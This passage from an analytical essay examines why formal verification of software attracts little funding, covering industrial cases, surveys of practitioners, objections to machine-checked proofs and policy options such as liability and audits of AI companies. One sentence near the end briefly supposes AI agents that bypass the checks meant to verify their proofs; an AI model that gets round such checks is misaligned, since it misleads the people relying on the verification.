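| Airbus software | Airbus and its passengers | Airbus | Yes, for each function | A 12-day course, plus specialists | Unit tests | Mandatory for new in-house software |
| Paris metro line 14 | RATP and its passengers | RATP, through its supplier | Yes | Months of manual proof | Unit tests | Suppliers reuse the method |
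| Intel's execution cluster | Intel | Intel | Yes | 20 person-years | Simulation | Standard practice |
| AWS's authorization engine | AWS and its customers | AWS | Yes: match the old engine | A team for four years | Testing | In use since 2024 |
| Large neural networks | Users and the public | Small public grants | Only for narrow properties | Few specialists | Testing and monitoring | Little money |
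| Safeguarded AI | The public | ARIA | For some software, not for a power grid | Experts on each system | General AI models | Moved to tools and code |
| AI-written proofs for 123 libraries | Users of the libraries | Anthropic and Theorem | Yes: no crashes | Little per proof | Fuzzing | Investment is growing |

Airbus, RATP, Intel and AWS all put proofs into regular use, and each had a precise specification and stood to lose heavily from a failure. Neither condition was enough on its own. CompCert has a precise specification, but few companies use CompCert because most lose little from a compiler bug. AI companies can lose customers and face lawsuits over a chatbot's harmful answer, but they have no specification to prove a chatbot against, so they pay for testing. These are all well-known cases, so they are a poor guide to projects that failed without anyone writing about them.

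### Five explanations

Scarce experts did slow seL4, since the group could not easily replace people who left. The Paris metro is the best evidence against expert scarcity as the explanation. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) reports that the few proofs that software could not find took only 7.1 person-months for line 14 and 4.6 for the later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. These figures leave out writing the specifications and building the tools. According to *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (Computer Things, 2021), line 14 took six years of work and required two new compilers.

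Some tools hide nearly all of the expertise that verification requires. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli et al., 2025) reports interviews with seven people at companies, such as ASML and Philips, that use Dezyne, a language for control software that looks much like an ordinary programming language. A model checker automatically searches each program for faults such as deadlocks, where parts of the program wait for one another forever. The interviewees said that their software improved with little disruption to their work, and that they handled large systems by dividing them into parts. The study probably understates the difficulties, because all the interviewees worked for companies that had adopted Dezyne and one of the paper's authors works for Dezyne's maker.

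For the largest programs, hiring more experts would not help much. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes from the few measurements available that the effort of a proof grows roughly with the square of the program's length. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. Even at the 8 person-years that the seL4 team expected a second kernel to take, verifying Linux would need 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years. This extrapolates a long way from a single kernel, and dividing a program into independent parts would slow the growth, but training more experts could not close a gap of that size.

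Perhaps nobody buys proofs because the people who would benefit from them are not the ones who would have to pay. In open-source software, every user of a library gains from a proof, but the library's maintainers bear the cost. For example, researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, but most programmers still use the unverified OpenSSL. Another obstacle was that miTLS has a different interface, so programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. The proof tool GPUVerify counts against this explanation. Companies were willing to pay for more reliable graphics software, and Google bought the team's fuzzing company, but GPUVerify kept running into the limits of its solvers.

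The best explanation for how little money goes to proofs about chatbots is that nobody can write a specification of what to prove. This explains much less about ordinary code. CompCert has one of the clearest specifications in software but few users, while Anthropic and Theorem built the largest verification project so far with a specification that required little more than that the code not crash.

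The defence contractors were discouraged because they could not count the repairs they had avoided. Woodcock and colleagues found the same problem across industry. In a draft of their survey, which covers 54 projects that used formal methods (the published version covers 62), 92% of projects reported better quality. Only 10% gave any view of the effect on cost, and slightly more of those reported an increase than a saving. Yet Intel has paid for proofs for two decades, even though nobody can count the recalls that never happened. One costly failure seems to have persuaded its managers more than any study could.

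Finally, proofs may be worth less than the alternatives. Computer Things argues that methods for making software correct compete on how much they deliver for their cost, and that most buyers do not need the last few per cent of correctness. For instance, many users might accept a messaging app that crashed once a week if it ran three times as fast. The free compiler LLVM supports this view, since its developers made it far more reliable by fixing bugs that random testing had found.

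In the 1980s, formal methods beat testing in a direct comparison. The chipmaker Inmos had two teams develop the arithmetic unit of a processor, the T800 transputer, at the same time. The team that used formal methods finished at least three months before the team that relied on testing, and Inmos estimated that each month's delay would cost $1 million. Engineers later found two bugs in the unit's microcode, one introduced by a faulty translation program and the other by someone optimising the code by hand.

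The best explanation for the lack of funding depends on what someone wants to prove. The low value of proofs is probably enough to explain why ordinary business software lacks them. For widely shared libraries, the main problem is that nobody who benefits has enough reason to pay. For AI behaviour, the main problem is the lack of a specification. The shortage of experts worsens these problems by making every proof more expensive, but it doesn't explain the lack of funding in these cases on its own.

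### What practitioners blame

People who work in verification give a different answer. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered American aerospace in 2013. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 prominent people in the field and received 130 replies. Brugger and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Each time, a lack of training or expertise came well ahead of cost:

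| Survey | Most common obstacle | Cost as an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, 31 people at nine organisations | Education: 27 responses | 6 responses |
| Garavel and colleagues, 130 experts | Engineers lack training: 71.5% | Too costly, with no immediate added value: 26.9% |
| Brugger and colleagues, 29 practitioners | Expertise: 19 | Cost relative to benefit: 10 |

These surveys mostly reached people who already believed in formal methods. Only 13.1% of the experts in 2020, who had built careers in the field, thought that other approaches to software quality outperformed formal methods. The aerospace researchers also chose people with a known interest in the subject, though some had never used it. People who teach verification will more readily notice that engineers cannot do it than that managers may not want it.

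Researchers got answers closer to the pattern in the cases when they asked about particular projects instead of obstacles in general. Of the 29 practitioners, 22 said that the decision to use proofs should depend on how critical the software is, and 11 said that proofs are feasible or useful only when the requirements are well defined. One called getting the user's intention into written form "the bottleneck". Garavel and colleagues also asked experts whether formal methods repay their cost, and 58.5% expected a profit in the medium and long term, while only 15.4% expected one immediately. A funder who must show results quickly would therefore have reason to fund other work, even if the experts are right about the later profit.

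Garavel and colleagues observed that companies were giving many engineers with expertise in formal methods new priorities, especially in AI. These companies had the experts and decided they would be more useful elsewhere. This is evidence of competition from AI, but it doesn't fit the simple explanation that companies want proofs and can't find anyone to write them.

The kind of formal method also matters. Among the projects Woodcock and colleagues surveyed, the share that used model checking rose from 14% in the 1990s to 59% in the 2000s. The share that used proof fell from 33% to 22%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Desktop computers became roughly 10,000 times more powerful over the two decades the survey covers. So the branch that could use more computing power grew, much as the expert-supply hypothesis predicts.

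Surveys rarely include customers who said no, but salespeople meet them. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, by an employee who had spent years on sales calls, reports that most conversations ended without a project that would have helped the client. Galois sells formal methods, so it has no obvious reason to understate demand for them.

One problem was that the benefits came late. A large proof delivers little until somebody finishes the main theorem, while a test suite finds bugs from its first week on. When clients asked what they could get for a modest budget, the answer was often a few definitions. If Galois then proposed eight times the money, most clients did not call back.

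Many clients also placed almost no value on fewer bugs. One maker of high-assurance systems told Galois that it neither won nor lost sales on reliability. But the company had to pass a compliance process before it could sell its product, and it was struggling to write millions of tests for that process by hand. It would gladly have paid for help writing them.

Clients who did buy verification often misunderstood what they had bought. When Galois verified parts of a cryptographic library for AWS, it wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs meant. These caveats tend to disappear as engineers explain the result to executives and executives explain it to the press, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. The amount of work was also hard to predict. Extending the proofs from a few fixed key lengths to keys of any length took almost as much work as the original proofs.

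### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) made an influential objection to verification that was unrelated to price. It argued that a written proof is only one step towards believing a theorem. Mathematicians also explain the proof to colleagues, simplify it, generalise it and use it in other work, which exposes errors. For example, another mathematician found the flaw in a false proof of the four-colour theorem after it had stood for eleven years. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will explain them to colleagues or reuse their ideas. The paper concluded that without this social process, people could believe such proofs only blindly.

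"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" raises two further objections. First, someone has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and no proof can show that they did this correctly. The paper gives the example of the French railways' payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. Second, real programs change constantly, and the paper argues that there is no reason to expect proving the changed version correct to be any easier than proving the original.

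The article appealed to readers outside universities. In a *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a computing manager at a services company, thanked the journal for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his programs. Leslie Lamport, the computer scientist who later created TLA+, also wrote a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). It came with a later comment that the article had made some excellent observations but compared sensible engineering with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters.

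Machine checking has since answered the complaint about reading. People have to trust the checker instead of the proof, and the survey *QED at Large* (2020) cites the principle that a checker should be as small and simple as possible. De Millo and colleagues imagined an automatic verifier that turned a 300-line program into a 20,000-line proof, and they predicted that it would never accept a real program. Rocq accepted Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries, which have roughly those proportions.

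An even longer proof appeared in November 2026. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, and wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Five days after the release, others published a version about 150 times shorter. People can evidently refine a proof that nobody could read, which De Millo and colleagues had thought impossible.

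Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who taught himself Lean with the help of AI, argues that they were right that a social process is needed but wrong about its eventual focus, which is now the statement being proved. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function can equal zero. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so the definition in its mathematical library assigned a value that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, the library's version of the hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Mathematicians noticed the risk, showed that the value was about −0.98 and explicitly excluded the point, all before Alpöge's proof existed.

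Few program specifications get that kind of attention. Thousands of mathematicians care how the zeta function is defined, but perhaps three people will ever review the rules for one company's payroll. The objection about specifications therefore still holds for most software. The objection about change partly holds, since 12 of the 29 practitioners in Brugger and colleagues' study named proof maintenance as a problem, and we don't yet know how much AI agents can reduce it.

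### What would change it

Policymakers and funders could act on each obstacle, but most of the available measures would do much more for code than for AI behaviour:

| Measure | Obstacle | Proofs about code | Proofs about AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for software | No buyer | Helps where one component has many users | Very little |
| Certification credit, procurement rules | No buyer; benefits hard to show | Helps | Only for narrow systems such as controllers |
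| Outside audits of AI companies | No buyer | May help with the software around models | No |
| Public specifications | No specification | Helps | Only for narrow properties |
| Shared benchmarks | Benefits hard to show | Helps | Helps somewhat |
| Training | Scarce experts | Helps slowly | Helps a little |
| Funding for maintenance | Scarce experts | Helps | Helps a little |

In the invented example, the developer had no reason to buy a £1 million proof, but it would break even on the proof if the law made it liable for £8 million of the customers' £20 million loss.

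The European Union has begun to move costs in this direction. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires companies that sell software or connected devices to ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and to fix new ones, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Most of these duties start in December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of their effect. The Act requires risk assessments and regular testing, but companies get no special credit for proof, so they may well find it cheaper to comply with more tests and faster patches.

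The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, comes closer to the example. It makes manufacturers liable when defective software, including AI, injures people, damages their property or destroys their data, and victims do not have to prove negligence. It does not cover the business losses that make up most of the cost of many software failures. It also exempts free software developed outside commercial activity, because strict liability could drive volunteers away. A company that builds such software into its product remains liable, which might persuade several companies to share the cost of a proof.

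Liability for AI behaviour would give companies a stronger reason to prevent harm, but it would not give them a property of the system to prove. They would most likely spend money on testing, monitoring and insurance.

**Certification and procurement.** Four people in the aerospace survey suggested that new contracts should require formal methods, and three suggested that certification should give credit for them or even require them. Computer Things called it very unlikely that governments would require proofs, and said that no existing regulation appeared to. An older European security standard came close, since its highest level required a formal proof. In the 1990s, part of Britain's National Westminster Bank voluntarily chose that level for Mondex, a card that stored electronic cash, because anyone who broke its security could in effect have printed money. This suggests that a strict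 standard is most useful to a buyer who already wants proof and needs a way to demand it from engineers.

Giving companies regulatory credit for proofs is probably a better policy than requiring proofs. A company loses nothing if proof does not suit its product, and such credit helped Airbus replace tests. However, it works only where regulators already demand expensive evidence, and changing a standard can take most of a decade. A general requirement would be riskier because companies could satisfy it by proving that their products meet specifications too weak to matter.

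**Audits of AI companies.** Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies had agreed to this in a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The standards could give credit for proofs about software that guards a model's parameters or confines AI agents, where a specification is feasible. Auditors could also publish the caveats of every proof a company advertises, in case the company's publicity leaves them out.

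It is too early to know whether the standards will mention proof. The companies choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, and few auditors can read a specification in Lean. Auditors will have to rely on tests to assess how the models behave, as everyone else does.

**Public specifications.** Mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis quickly because they had agreed on a formal statement in advance. Fukui proposes a public registry of such statements, where anyone can submit a proof for a machine to check. A collection called Formal Conjectures already does part of this for open problems in mathematics. A similar library for software could begin with components that billions of devices share. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests SQLite, a database with 156,000 lines of code; libcurl, a network data transfer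 library with 149,000; and zlib, a compression library with 55,000.

The initial cost would be modest. If an expert needs three days to review each specification, as on the larger projects in the Vero benchmark, 1,000 specifications would take 3,000 days and cost about £3.3 million at £1,100 a day. Programs as large as SQLite would take far longer. The library would also need permanent editors, because an error in a shared specification would affect everyone who relied on it. The library could include rules for what an AI agent may read, spend or send, but it would not make harm any easier to define.

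Shared benchmarks gave DARPA's managers a way to judge speech recognition without understanding it, and the neural network verification competition does the same for verification tools. In a 2020 survey, 53.1% of experts thought that building benchmarks and datasets would greatly help adoption in industry, but only 26.9% thought the same of giving software competitions more resources and credit. The usual objection to benchmarks is that researchers start optimizing for the score. A benchmark for proofs also doesn't test whether its specifications are correct.

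Organisers could address this by scoring the specifications as well. One team would write a rule for a small AI system, and a second team would win points for every output that obeyed the rule but that human judges found unacceptable. This would measure how far the best attempts to define harm fall short, though it would not produce a definition. A first trial would cost a few hundred thousand pounds, making it one of the cheapest ways to learn about proofs of AI behaviour.

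**Training.** Of the experts surveyed in 2020, 83.8% favoured intensive courses for a few students and a gentle introduction for many. Brugger and colleagues recommend teaching with complete systems instead of small isolated exercises. Short courses can work when specialists have prepared the tools, as at Airbus, or when a model checker does the searching, as at AWS. But training alone does not create jobs. If universities doubled the number of verification graduates while buyers stayed as indifferent as Galois found them, many of those graduates would end up in AI.

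The skills worth teaching have also changed. When agents write most of the proofs, a company mainly needs people who can write a specification, list its assumptions and notice when an agent has bypassed the check. Those skills would be useful for narrow AI systems too, though people who had them still would not know what a chatbot's specification should be.

**Maintenance.** Grants usually pay for a new tool or proof and end soon after it works. In 2020, two thirds of the experts agreed that researchers put too little effort into making tools usable and robust, and many explained that universities reward new publications and funders rarely pay for upkeep. In 2025, eight of the practitioners complained that proofs broke after small changes. Some of the best-known tools, such as UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing constraints, come from groups that have worked on one tool for decades.

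Long contracts with a fixed sum for upkeep would help keep such groups together, and could have spared the seL4 team much of its trouble. Their main drawback is that they may preserve tools nobody needs anymore, or pay people to repair broken proofs that agents could soon repair for very little. A funder could reduce the first risk by tying renewal every few years to the number of outside projects that still depend on the tool.
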